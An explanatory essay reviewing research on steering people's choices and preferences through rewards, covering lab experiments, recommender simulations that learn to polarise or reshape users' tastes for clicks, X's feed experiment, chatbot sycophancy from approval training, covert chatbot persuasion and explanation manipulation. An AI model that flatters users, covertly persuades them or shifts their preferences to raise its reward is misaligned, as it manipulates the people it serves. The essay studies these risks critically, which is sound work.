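An L of 0 means indifference, and an L of 1.1 means choosing the first option about 75 per cent of the time. If Ruth keeps choosing one option and receives nothing, her L may shift each time until it reaches a level where another unrewarded choice doesn't change it. Li and colleagues call such a level a *fixed point*.

In the two-option task, George and colleagues found that the fixed point for unrewarded choices was −0.24 without steering and 1.11 with it. If positive numbers favour the target, people at these levels would choose it 44 and 75 per cent of the time. After a run of unrewarded choices, an unsteered person would then slightly favour the alternative, while a steered person would still favour the target. The researchers conclude that steering influences individual choices and also changes the whole pattern by which preferences develop.

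That conclusion may be too strong. A small network only approximates how people learn, and steered people see unusual sequences of rewards. Fitting the network to those sequences could move its fixed points even if people's learning rule stayed the same, just as straight lines fitted to different parts of a curve have different slopes. A fixed point can also change a lot while behaviour changes little. In the key-pressing task, the fixed point for the rare signal changed from −2.81 to 1.32, yet people in Dezfouli and colleagues' experiment made only about two more errors in 350 trials. A fixed point describes where a long run of identical trials would lead, but the rare signal appeared on only one trial in ten.

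George and colleagues also report that people's baseline fixed points predicted how susceptible they were to steering, with a correlation of −0.60. That is a strong relationship for individual behaviour, though it leaves nearly two-thirds of the variation unexplained. The 36 per cent of people who resisted steering were close to indifferent at baseline.

If susceptibility means how far a person moves from her baseline, part of this correlation could be automatic. Suppose steering brings everyone to an L of 1. Someone who starts at −1 moves by 2, and someone who starts at 0 moves by 1, so each extra unit at baseline goes with one unit less movement. George and colleagues found 0.86 units less movement for each extra unit at baseline. Random error in measuring the baseline would push the result in the same direction, because a person whose baseline was measured as too low would seem to move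 further. A better test would measure people under ordinary rewards, steer the same people later, and check whether the baseline predicts their choices under steering. In Dezfouli and colleagues' two-option experiment, the unsteered data came from different people than the steered data.

George and colleagues propose using the method to audit systems that control rewards. An auditor would fit a small network to each user's records, find the fixed point for unrewarded choices, and flag users whose fixed points had drifted outside the range found in people who weren't being steered. Such a check would be useful because people have difficulty noticing when they are being covertly steered, but it would require a long enough record for each user. Li and colleagues found that tiny networks needed 500 to 3,000 trials per subject before they outperformed simpler models. First training a larger network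 on many subjects reduced this to 350 trials in one task with mice. The same approach worked for people with 150 to 200 trials each, which is still more than the 100 in the two-option task.

The auditor would also need to know how unsteered users behave, which could be difficult if a service controls the rewards that all its users see. A flagged user might have changed for reasons other than steering. Ruth's response to an empty phone screen, for example, could shift because she has made new friends. Even if she had been steered, the drift would not show whether steering had helped or harmed her. The same measurements could also help someone find the people who are easiest to steer.

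### Steering without an explanation

Dezfouli and colleagues' program and RaCaS each led people to the target about 70 per cent of the time, in separate experiments with different participants. Dezfouli and colleagues' program used a network that predicts choices without explaining them, while RaCaS was based on a possibly mistaken hunch about patterns. A designer can therefore steer people's choices without a true theory of why they choose as they do.

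This weakens Dan and Loewenstein's proposal to judge models by how well they steer choices. Their simulations showed that a model that predicts badly produces bad schedules, but a model can predict well for the wrong reasons. A schedule designed for a value-based learner might steer someone well even if that person relies on memory and repetition and stores no values, like the learners Collins simulated. The comparison would be more informative if researchers also tested how well each model predicts something other than the share of target choices, such as which mistakes people repeat or what they do when the pattern stops.

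Someone who can predict how a person's next choice depends on her past choices and rewards knows her policy, and can steer her by arranging rewards that exploit it. He doesn't need to know what she wants, so he doesn't have to solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem of separating her wants from her mistakes.

### Steered choices and changed preferences

People who chose the target 70 per cent of the time may have changed only their beliefs about which option paid, or developed a tendency to press one side. They wanted cents before the session and probably still wanted them at the end. Either change counts as a preference change if preferences are just summaries of choices, but neither shows that steering changed what people found rewarding.

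A simple follow-up could help to separate these possibilities. After the last trial, an experimenter could tell participants that both options had held 25 rewards, then let them keep choosing, with both options certain to pay equally. People who had favoured the target because of a mistaken estimate should lose most of their preference, at least if they believed the experimenter. People with a habit might keep choosing the target, though 100 trials may be too few to build one. Those willing to give up money to keep choosing the target might have come to like it for its own sake. Repeating the choices a month later would show whether any of these effects lasted.

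The stakes were also very low. Participants in the competition received 40 cents for taking part, plus a cent for each reward. Under RaCaS, earnings differed by about 3 cents between those who divided their choices evenly and the rest. With so little to gain, many people may have preferred an easy routine to searching for a better strategy. Someone choosing a job or a pension would have more reason to check whether the alternative was worse, and could ask other people what they had found.

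Shani-Narkiss and colleagues contrast their result with a meta-analysis of nudges, which are subtle changes in how people encounter a choice. After correction for journals' tendency to publish positive results, nudges had an average effect of only 0.04 standard deviations, against 1.16 for RaCaS. The researchers acknowledge that RaCaS might work less well outside the laboratory, but they regard its result as a lower bound on what such a schedule could achieve, because they chose several design features arbitrarily and could improve them. A lower bound is plausible for the same task. In other settings, a designer would rarely control every reward a person receives, though a recommender system or chatbot can keep adjusting to the same person for far longer than 100 choices.

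## Influence by recommender systems, health apps and chatbots

A music app could steer Ruth by using a model of her as a learner, which might predict that ten jazz tracks this week will make her want more jazz next month. Or the app could itself learn by reinforcement, with her clicks as its reward, and repeat whatever has brought clicks before. If some sequence of tracks changes Ruth in a way that brings more clicks, the app can find it by trial and error, even if nobody at the company knows why it works.

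In the laboratory, Dan and Loewenstein's fixed schedules relied only on a model of the learner, while Dezfouli and colleagues' program combined the two approaches.

The best-documented cases among deployed systems are those that learn by reinforcement. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) credits YouTube and Meta with leading work on such recommenders, and *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) says that Facebook had begun to use them. Both accounts are second-hand and several years old, so they don't show how much of any current feed depends on the method. Trials of health apps have used reinforcement learning to choose messages, and developers train many chatbots on people's ratings of their replies. The clearest examples of systems that also predict how a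 user's tastes will change come from laboratories and simulations.

A system can also steer people's decisions by modelling how they decide, even if it doesn't model how they learn. Li and Yin, in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, asked people to make judgements with an AI's advice, such as whether a person earned over $50,000 a year. They fitted a small network to the decisions of 42 to 80 people per task, which predicted decisions with 65 to 79 per cent accuracy. They then used it to alter the explanations given with the advice, but left the advice unchanged. The altered explanations could make new participants' decisions significantly less fair to a chosen group, or improve their decisions in most tasks, and people generally noticed nothing odd.

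### What a recommender can gain by changing its users

Suppose a video app shows Ruth 30 clips and receives a reward of 1 for each click. She clicks on 30 per cent of music clips and, at first, on 10 per cent of sport clips. Each sport clip she sees makes her 5 percentage points more likely to click on the next one, up to a limit of 75 per cent. Her response to music never changes.

| Clips shown so far | Expected clicks if all are music | Expected clicks if all are sport |
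|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 9 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 30 | 9 | 18 |

A *myopic* recommender, which is optimized only for the next click, would show music. A recommender rewarded for total clicks over 30 clips would do better to show sport, and would get twice as many clicks by changing what Ruth likes to watch. This could happen without its designers intending it, if they rewarded clicks over a long period without penalizing the change in Ruth's preferences.

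Carroll and colleagues suggest that some tastes would bring a real recommender more engagement than others, because there may be more content to satisfy them or because people with strong tastes may click more than people with mild ones. In their simulation, some tastes brought more engagement because users who had them chose more predictably. They represented each user's tastes as a direction on a circle and started everyone near the same point. Users chose items that suited their tastes, and their tastes drifted towards whatever they expected the recommender to offer. Users chose less randomly in two regions of the circle, so a recommender that moved their tastes there could serve them more reliably.

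The researchers scored the items users chose against three sets of tastes: the users' tastes at the time, their initial tastes, and the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations. They also trained one recommender on all three scores, which penalised it for shifting users' tastes too far.

| Recommender | Tastes at the time | Starting tastes | Tastes under random recommendations |
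|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Reinforcement learning with a penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The reinforcement learning recommender produced the most engagement, but users' eventual choices scored slightly below zero when judged by their initial preferences. The myopic recommender shifted users in the same direction, though less far, so a myopic system can still influence people.

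The penalised recommender did best on the two scores in the last columns, as expected, since it was trained on them. It got 30 per cent less engagement than the recommender without a penalty, and also less than the myopic one. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but it would matter to a company that earns money from engagement.

A company would also have to estimate its users' tastes from their clicks. Carroll and colleagues trained a model on records of simulated choices to estimate tastes and predict how they would change under a new recommender. The penalised system scored higher than the unpenalised one under the model's estimates, as it did under the true tastes. However, the model relied on an assumed rule for how people choose given their tastes, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that such a rule can't be inferred from behaviour alone.

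Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a system that recommended 30 political articles to each of five users, choosing each time from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. One user began with a 40 per cent chance of clicking on left-wing articles and a 10 per cent chance for each of the other two kinds. The researchers assumed that seeing an article from the opposing side would make a user more likely to click on articles from her own side, up to a limit of 75 per cent.

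The recommender learned a strategy that exploited this assumption. With a left-wing user, it first showed mostly left-wing and centrist articles, which revealed her leaning. It then showed her mainly right-wing articles, although she rarely clicked on them. This made her more partisan, and the recommender showed her left-wing articles for the second half of the session. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It couldn't polarise the centrist user, so it recommended what she already liked. The recommender also used this strategy with users it hadn't encountered in training.

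A much simpler program earned similar rewards by recommending at random for the first third of the session and then staying with whichever source had the best click rate. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because their recommender kept learning to polarise users even though a policy that didn't aim at polarisation would have done about as well. The result also suggests that a company could give up the polarising strategy without losing much reward, at least in this small simulation.

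Both simulations show what a recommender could learn if people changed in the assumed way, but neither gives evidence that people do. Kasirzadeh and Evans based their assumption on studies in which exposure to opposing views increased polarisation, but they greatly simplified the effect. Carroll and colleagues chose their set-up so that a reinforcement learner would act on its incentive to change users, and they note that not every real setting would have this property.

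### Experiments on real feeds

Experiments with real users can show whether a feed changes people, but usually not whether it has learned to do so. In the largest recent test, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned American users of X to either its chronological or its algorithmic feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. The chronological feed showed posts from accounts the user followed, newest first. The algorithmic feed reordered these and added posts from other accounts. The main analysis covers 4,965 people.

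About a quarter of participants had been using the chronological feed. Among them, those who switched to the algorithmic feed became more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined measure of policy priorities and views of current events. For example, 25 per cent of those who switched called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Those who switched were also less likely to have cut down their use of X. Their party loyalty and hostility to the other party did not change detectably.

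Among people who were already using the algorithm, switching it off had no significant effect on any of these political measures. An earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election also found no political effect from replacing the algorithmic feed with a chronological one. These results could mean that algorithmic feeds don't influence political views, or that their influence persists after they are switched off.

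Gauthier and colleagues found one way the algorithm's influence could last. The algorithm showed people more posts by conservative activists, and those who had switched to it became more likely to follow such accounts. The share of posts from conservative accounts in these people's chronological feeds would be 9 percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched. Someone who turned the algorithm off would therefore keep seeing much of what it had introduced her to.

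Influence can persist without a stored value or a habit. If Ruth follows twenty new accounts, they keep affecting what she sees even if she responds to posts the same way as before. The learning models describe changes inside a person, so someone using them could mistake a lasting change in Ruth's surroundings for a change in Ruth.

People who choose a chronological feed may react differently from people who accept the default. The researchers reweighted the groups to match on characteristics such as age and education and got similar results, but they couldn't rule out differences in personality. Democrats' views hardly changed, so the average change comes mainly from Republicans and independents.

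The experiment also does not show that X's algorithm had learned to make people conservative because conservative users click more. The political shift could be a by-product of selecting popular posts, since posts in the algorithmic feed had far more likes, an average of 13,212 against 2,781. To test for the strategy seen in the simulations, researchers would need to compare two recommenders that differ only in how far ahead their rewards extend, and see whether the one with the longer horizon moves users further towards tastes that are easy to serve.

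A separate team isolated one feature of X's algorithmic feed by using a browser extension to move posts expressing partisan animosity and anti-democratic attitudes up or down. According to Gauthier and colleagues, this affected how people felt about the opposing party, whereas switching the whole algorithm on or off had not. The content a feed promotes may therefore matter more than whether an algorithm orders it.

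### Prompts to exercise and take medicine

A health app can use the same methods for a goal that its user shares. The REINFORCE trial, described in *The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence* (2024), randomly assigned 60 people with poorly controlled diabetes to a text-messaging program or a control group. Everyone received an electronic pill bottle, and people in the program also received up to one text a day. Reinforcement learning adapted the content of the texts to what each person responded to. The researchers concluded that the approach may be a promising way to improve medication adherence.

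Because the control group received no messages, the comparison can't separate the effect of the learning from the effect of getting a daily reminder. The trial was also small. If the researchers split the participants evenly, a simple comparison of the groups would have had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 0.7 standard deviations or more, which is a large effect for text messages.

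*Refinement and Adaption of Reinforcement Learning to Personalize Behavioral Messaging* describes a plan for a later trial comparing tailored and untailored texts, each sent up to once a day, among people with type 2 diabetes at a community health centre. This design is better suited to testing the tailoring because both groups get messages, so a difference between them would be evidence that it helps. *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning* reports a randomised trial that took the method beyond medication, with an app that tracks people's daily steps.

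Even a large effect on adherence would not show that patients had changed in a lasting way if the trial measured their behaviour only while the messages continued. Suppose an app has learned that Ruth takes a walk if it prompts her at five o'clock. She may walk because the prompt reminds her of something she already wanted to do. If she keeps walking at five after the prompts stop, she may have formed a habit or found that she enjoys it. The devaluation test or a rating of the walks could help to tell which.

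Optimizing for long-term results creates the danger in a recommender, but it can be an advantage in a health app. Suppose each prompt makes Ruth more likely to walk that day, but daily prompts annoy her so much that she eventually mutes the app. A system that learns only from her immediate response would keep sending them every day, while one rewarded for her walking over several months could learn to skip some days.

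Similar systems might help people who use their phones compulsively. *Management of Behavioral Addictions via Artificial Intelligence based Digital Technologies*, a book-length review by Eken, Solak and colleagues (2026), describes how reinforcement learning could be used against compulsive gambling, gaming and social media use. The system's state would include the person's craving, mood and surroundings. Its actions might be a breathing exercise, a delay before an app opens, or a suggestion to contact someone. It would receive a reward when craving fell or the person avoided a relapse.

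Eken and colleagues describe this design but report no trial results. They list serious obstacles. Relapses are rare and may come long after the action that contributed to them, people's behaviour changes while the system is still learning, and a bad experiment could harm someone vulnerable. They therefore call for tests on past data and in simulations, with human oversight, before anyone uses such a system with patients.

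Their list of possible rewards also includes better engagement with the app, which is risky for someone trying to use her phone less. If an app gets a reward whenever Ruth opens it, it may learn to send her prompts that bring her back to the screen, where the group chat is one tap away. The review warns that points, nudges and constant monitoring can reproduce the compulsive patterns they are meant to treat.

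### Chatbots trained on approval

Many chatbots get part of their training from *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People say which of two replies they prefer. A program called a reward model learns to give each reply a score that predicts these judgements, usually through a softmax on the scores with β set to 1. Training then adjusts the chatbot to produce replies with higher scores. In the standard procedure, the chatbot learns from many people's judgements before Ruth uses it, so it isn't experimenting on her in particular.

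Suppose 70 per cent of raters prefer a reply that praises their business plan to one that points out a flaw. The praising reply then scores about 0.85 higher. A chatbot trained only to raise its score will learn to praise such plans for everyone, including people who, like the other 30 per cent, would rather hear about the flaw. Researchers call this tendency to flatter and agree *sycophancy*.

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT that had made it excessively flattering. The company later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened another reward that had kept flattery in check. The incident shows that approval can train a chatbot to say what people like to hear, but not how hearing it affects them. Praise might strengthen Ruth's tendency to consult the chatbot, as likes might strengthen her tendency to post, or she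 might learn to discount praise she gets every time.

To test whether a flattering chatbot makes people dependent on it, researchers could randomly assign people to a flattering or a candid version for several months, then withdraw the chatbot and see how readily each group makes decisions without help. Ratings given seconds after a reply can't measure dependence, which would take time to develop. Finding that heavy users rely more on a chatbot would not be enough either, because people who already want more help will use it more.

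Training a chatbot on users' approval may also discourage some forms of influence. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, replayed 437 opening messages from users to a chatbot instructed to persuade either covertly or openly. A reward model scored the covert replies 0.41 standard deviations higher than the open ones. If the score reflects what users like, training on approval would tend to steer a chatbot away from open argument and towards influence that people accept more easily.

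### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez and colleagues tested how well such quiet influence works. They built their own chatbot service and had people use it for four weeks, long enough to become familiar with it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups. In one group, the chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end, one of these groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

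| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change on the attitude scale, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a specific proposal, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |
| 95% confidence interval for the change in support | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

The specific proposal was a basic income of $1,500 a month. The covert effect on that measure could have been zero, though the broader attitude scale suggests a small real change.

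The chatbot made the covert argument in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, even though the researchers paid people to have at least ten conversations a week and chose a topic related to work, money and AI. After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered the argument. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page, and by the end that share had risen to 60 per cent.

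Lack of exposure explains only part of the difference. Velez and colleagues estimated an effect of 0.068 standard deviations on people who heard the argument because of their assignment, still less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect. The messages on basic income were also shorter, with a median of 54 words in each covert conversation and 212 in the open one.

If small influences add up, people who heard the argument more often should have changed more. The researchers used conversations from before the experiment to predict who would give the chatbot the most opportunities to persuade them. The top third averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations and the bottom third 0.78, but there was no sign of a larger effect in the top third. Weekly surveys didn't show a growing effect either. With so few conversations per person, however, the experiment could easily have missed a slow build-up.

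The timing of the surveys favours the open conversation, because participants gave their views immediately after it, while some gave their views weeks after hearing the covert argument. In an earlier part of the study, people discussed social media with a chatbot that presented it favourably. Their attitudes moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and about 60 per cent of that change remained three weeks later. If the effect of the open conversation faded at a similar rate, it would still be much larger than the effect of the covert argument.

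These results make it less likely that a company could transform its users' opinions by slipping occasional arguments into their conversations. Even though this attempt was restrained, users in the covert group rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

The covert chatbot results are weaker evidence about gradual shaping by reward. The chatbot followed a fixed instruction to argue. It didn't learn from each user's reactions or reward people for moving towards the intended view. It also had to wait for a suitable topic, whereas flattery can appear in almost any reply. X's algorithm had far more opportunities because about half the posts it showed were political. Its effect over seven weeks, 0.12 standard deviations, was more than three times that of the chatbot, although the two studies measured different attitudes. Gradual influence may depend heavily on how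 often a system can exert it, and the chatbot had few opportunities.

### Training people to fit a model

A reward model depends on what people say they prefer, and a designer can change what they say without trying to change what they value. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, did this with a simple driving game. Players lost a point for each move, gained a point for each coin and gained 50 for reaching the goal. The researchers taught participants these rewards and then asked them to compare short stretches of driving.

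People who know the rewards exactly can still compare partial routes in different ways. Suppose a car starts five moves from a goal worth 50 points, loses a point with each move and gains a point for collecting a coin. On route A it makes three moves, collects a coin and ends six moves from the goal. On route B it makes three moves straight towards the goal and ends two moves away. Route A has earned −2 points so far and route B −3, so a person who adds up the points earned prefers A. But the best possible final score is now 42 on route A and 45 on route B, so a person who judges the quality of the decisions prefers B. An algorithm that assumes the wrong method will infer the wrong values from the person's choice.

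Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make people fit a model of preferences, whereas researchers usually look for a model that describes people better. Whichever model they chose, showing participants the totals it uses moved their answers towards it, and so did teaching them to calculate those totals. Changing the question from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" had a smaller effect in the same direction. Asking which path reflected better decision-making had no clear effect.

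When participants moved to a new game, those who had learned to add up points still did so, but training in judging decisions no longer made a detectable difference. Participants trained to judge decisions reported more difficulty concentrating, and people already tended to judge decisions without being taught. Each trained group had only ten people, and the main tests compared individual answers, many from each person, so a few unusual participants could have influenced the results.

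Answers that fit the model better usually, but not always, helped the algorithm recover the game's rewards. One group successfully learned to add up points, but the algorithm learned comparatively poorly from their answers. Answers can therefore fit a model and still lack the information needed to recover the rewards.

The same problem affects any service that tracks its users' preferences through ratings. If an app changes its question from "Did you enjoy this?" to "Was this worth your time?", Ruth may start giving lower ratings to the same clips. A model fitted to her ratings could then show a change in her tastes when only the question has changed.

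## Which preferences to serve when a person's preferences change

Even if a music app could measure Ruth's tastes perfectly, its designers would still have to decide which tastes it should serve if hers changed. Telling the app to "give people what they want" wouldn't be enough, because it could do that either by finding music Ruth likes or by getting her to like the music it has.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, a woman with health problems who asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget all that and order fast food. The assistant must either overrule what she wants now or disregard the instructions she gave for exactly this situation. In another version, the assistant has learned that Alice ends up more satisfied if it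 soothes her worries about her health, so it does, and she goes back to eating badly without guilt. She is truly satisfied, but she would have been horrified by this outcome when she first asked for help.

### A model in which help can change what a person wants

A standard model of a decision-making system has states, actions, a rule for how actions lead from one state to the next, and a single reward function. Carroll and colleagues add a *cognitive state*, θ, which covers everything in a person that affects how she evaluates what the system does, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ. An action a can change both the outside state s and the cognitive state, with probabilities

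P(next s, next θ | s, θ, a)

This is the dynamic-reward decision process, or DR-MDP.

In this model, the reward function R_θ gives the score that a person in state θ would assign to an action, as estimated by the best available method of learning her preferences. This score need not be the signal that drives her learning, and she can score situations she isn't in. For example, Alice can decide on Monday what the assistant should do when she craves a burger on Friday, and on Friday she may score the same action differently. The model also treats a change in her scores as a change of reward function even if only her beliefs have changed. Carroll and colleagues would prefer to model beliefs separately, but they doubt that current methods can separate them from preferences.

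A policy is best by the standards of θ if it has the highest expected total of R_θ over the whole period. A case is *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is best by the standards of every θ the person could reach. Alice's case is ambiguous if on Monday she would want the assistant to refuse and on Friday she would want it to obey.

A modeller can always turn a changing reward function into a fixed one by making θ part of the state, but still has to decide how the fixed function should score an action that Alice judges differently on Monday and Friday.

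### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, and wouldn't want an AI system to show him any even if he came to believe them. At each step the system can push conspiracy theories at him, which makes him a believer, or do nothing, which keeps him a non-believer or makes him one again. Each push scores −100 by his original standards and +100 by a believer's. Opposite policies are best under the two sets of standards, so the case is normatively ambiguous.

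Suppose the system maximises *real-time reward*, which scores each step by the standards Bob has at that step. The first push scores −100 because he isn't yet a believer, and each later push scores +100. Suppose also that doing nothing scores 10 by his original standards.

| Steps the system plans for | Total if it never pushes | Total if it always pushes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
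| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

The system will push Bob whenever it plans for more than two steps. Recommenders trained on clicks with reinforcement learning have roughly this objective, because each click reflects what the user likes at the time.

Someone could accept the result and argue that, if the scores are right, Bob gains more as a believer than he lost by becoming one. Carroll and colleagues reply that this assumes we can add up a person's scores over time and compare the scores of his different selves, and philosophers dispute both assumptions. One might also suspect that −100 is too mild, and that Bob's original objection should grow with the number of steps until it outweighs everything that follows. But the believer could raise his own scores in response, and the two could keep outdoing each other forever. This doesn't rule out counting the believer's satisfaction, but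 the total depends on how much weight each version of Bob gets, and nobody knows how to set those weights.

### Holding people to their earlier preferences

One remedy is the *initial reward* objective, which scores every step by the standards Bob had at the start. Under this objective, the system never pushes Bob if he is not yet a believer when it learns his preferences. If he is already a believer, its best policy is to keep pushing. If he then lost his belief by chance, the system would push him back into it against his current wishes. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Similarly, if a client endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought when a therapy chatbot learned his preferences, the chatbot could encourage those patterns when he might otherwise have come to question them.

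Asking Bob again later may not free him, since a believer will ask to stay as he is. Asking often can also pick up changes that don't last. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), a conversation with a language model shifted people's value priorities towards personal concerns, although the model named no values and had no persuasive aim. The shift was about as large as those from deliberate attempts to change values, but it had faded by the next task. A system that updated its record of someone's values right after such a conversation would store a preference that soon faded.

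*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that how a system should respond to unstable moral judgements depends on why they change. The system could give people's later judgements more weight if they are better considered, but it should use a learning method that tolerates noise if the judgements only fluctuate. The same record of answers could fit either explanation.

An AI assistant that serves a person's initial preferences can still change the person, which this approach was meant to avoid. In a case that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. He would dislike living as a poet and would score each step of that life at −10. His initial preferences still imply that the assistant should make him a poet and keep him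 one, however long he is miserable.

### Eight objectives compared

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives a designer might choose. In the table, a person's "natural course" is how her preferences would develop if the system did nothing.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Influence it rewards | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Any change that raises later scores enough to repay its cost | Makes Bob a believer |
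| Final reward | The person at the end | Any change that ends in approval | Makes Bob a believer even when planning for one step |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Whatever best serves her starting preferences | Keeps Bob a believer if he starts as one; makes Derek miserable |
| Natural-shifts reward | The person as she would be on her natural course | Whatever that person would favour | Makes Derek miserable; can't aim at improvements beyond the natural course |
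| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, with her preferences kept on their natural course | None | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Influence that pays off at once | Serves clickbait; can't plan |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen as the correct one | Whatever that version favours | Someone has to choose the version, and serving it can still change her |
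| ParetoUD | Every version she could become | Only influence that every version finds at least as good as inaction | Often permits only inaction |

Final reward gives a system the most freedom to influence people. One push is enough to make Bob a believer, and he then scores that push +100 in hindsight. Raters who help train chatbots also judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them. Carroll and colleagues therefore compare the usual training method to final reward, though that method looks more like myopic reward if each reply counts as one step.

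Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, is short for "Pareto-efficient and unambiguously desirable". A policy qualifies only if every version of the person would score it at least as highly as inaction. Among these, the system picks a policy that it can't improve for one version without making it worse for another. In their example, Taylor is stuck choosing between becoming a cook and a teacher. Taylor the cook and Taylor the teacher would each prefer their own career, but all versions of Taylor agree that staying stuck is worst, so the system may encourage either.

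For Bob, ParetoUD permits only inaction, because his original self objects to every push. It avoids harm by giving every version of a person a veto, even versions with poor judgement. A version of Alice who wanted only fast food could block help that every other version of her would welcome.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk unwanted influence or are too cautious to be useful in many settings. They give examples of each objective going wrong, but these don't prove that every possible objective must fail.

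In another example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100. Once energised, she scores it at +100, even for times when she is tired. Apart from their names, the states, actions and scores are the same as Bob's. Yet many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the other system to leave Bob alone. No objective that uses only the scores and the rules for how they change can produce both results.

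A designer could add information that distinguishes the two cases, such as whether the influence depends on falsehoods, but would first have to decide which differences matter. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people usually help each other acceptably without a theory of how to treat someone whose preferences change.

### How far ahead the system plans

A system that plans only two steps ahead won't push Bob, and no system can learn a scheme that takes longer than its planning horizon. Longer horizons make influence more attractive, which Carroll and colleagues prove for a person who has two possible reward functions and can't switch back from the second. If the average real-time reward she can get in the long run is higher after the switch than before it, a system that maximises real-time reward will cause the switch once its horizon is long enough. The reward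 lost in changing her is limited, while the gain continues at every later step.

Short horizons create a different problem. A system that optimizes only for the next click will serve clickbait, even though clickbait reduces the user's trust later. A system that plans further ahead can take that loss into account, and YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

Some influence scores higher than doing nothing only at intermediate horizons. In another constructed example, influencing a person scores −10 in each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on. Doing nothing scores 1 at every step. Influence has the higher total for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. At 5 steps, the early losses still leave it behind, and by 16 the falling scores have put it behind again. A designer who found this system harmless at 5 and 16 steps would be wrong to assume it was harmless at 10.

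A system's real horizon can also be longer than it appears. Suppose a recommender chooses one video at a time, always showing the one that it predicts will lead to the longest viewing session. If its operators keep retraining the predictions on the results of its choices, and the predictions are accurate enough, it will approach the policy that reinforcement learning would find for the whole session.

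### Past, present and future desires

Long before anyone had to design an AI assistant, philosophers asked how a person should choose when her desires will change. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit examined the common view that a rational person gives equal weight to every part of her life. If her future desires count as much as her present ones, it seems that her past desires should count too. Parfit imagined that when he was young he wanted above all to be a poet, and wanted this whether or not the desire lasted. Few people would think he still had a reason to write poetry after losing all interest in it. But if past desires don't count, then it matters when a person has a desire, and someone who acts only on present desires can't be called irrational merely for treating different times differently.

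The best reply is that past and future desires differ because a person will enjoy having a future desire fulfilled, but not one they no longer have. This also strengthens the case for pushing Bob, because the believer he becomes will enjoy what the system shows him. To avoid that result, a defender of the reply has to add a condition about how a desire came about.

Parfit also described a young Russian socialist who expects to inherit large estates and fears that his ideals will fade. He signs a document that will give the land to the peasants and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he later begs her to. Parfit thought she might reasonably feel that the older man couldn't release her from her promise to the young man. Alice's assistant is in a similar position. But the older man may have learned something, and so may Alice. If nobody could release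 the assistant from an instruction, Alice couldn't correct one that turned out to be a mistake.

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew treats a person's past, present and future selves somewhat like the members of a group. A rational choice maximises a weighted average of their utilities. Selves who share more of the present self's memories and values can get more weight, and past selves can have a claim because of the sacrifices they made. If Bob's original self has a weight of 0.7 and the believer 0.3, a push is worth

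0.7 × (−100) + 0.3 × 100 = −40

so it counts as harmful. This approach allows future selves to matter without letting any possible future self take over.

The main difficulty is that the weights depend on which self is choosing. Once Bob is a believer, the believer is his present self, and if the weights swap, the same push is worth +40. Carroll and colleagues raise the related concern that reassessing the weights at every decision could produce inconsistent plans. Pettigrew's approach could avoid this by fixing the weights at the start, but if Bob started as a believer, he would then always have a believer's weights. Pettigrew places few strict limits on the weights, so a person can decide how much her future selves matter to her. But if an AI system used the method, its designer might end up deciding for her.

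In *Transformative Experience* (2014), Laurie Paul questions whether people can make such calculations. Some experiences, such as having a first child, teach people something they couldn't have learned any other way and also change what they care about most. Someone deciding whether to have a child can't know what being a parent will be like for her, so on Paul's account she can't assign it a value by imagining it. Paul suggests that she ask instead whether she wants to discover what that life is like and who she would become.

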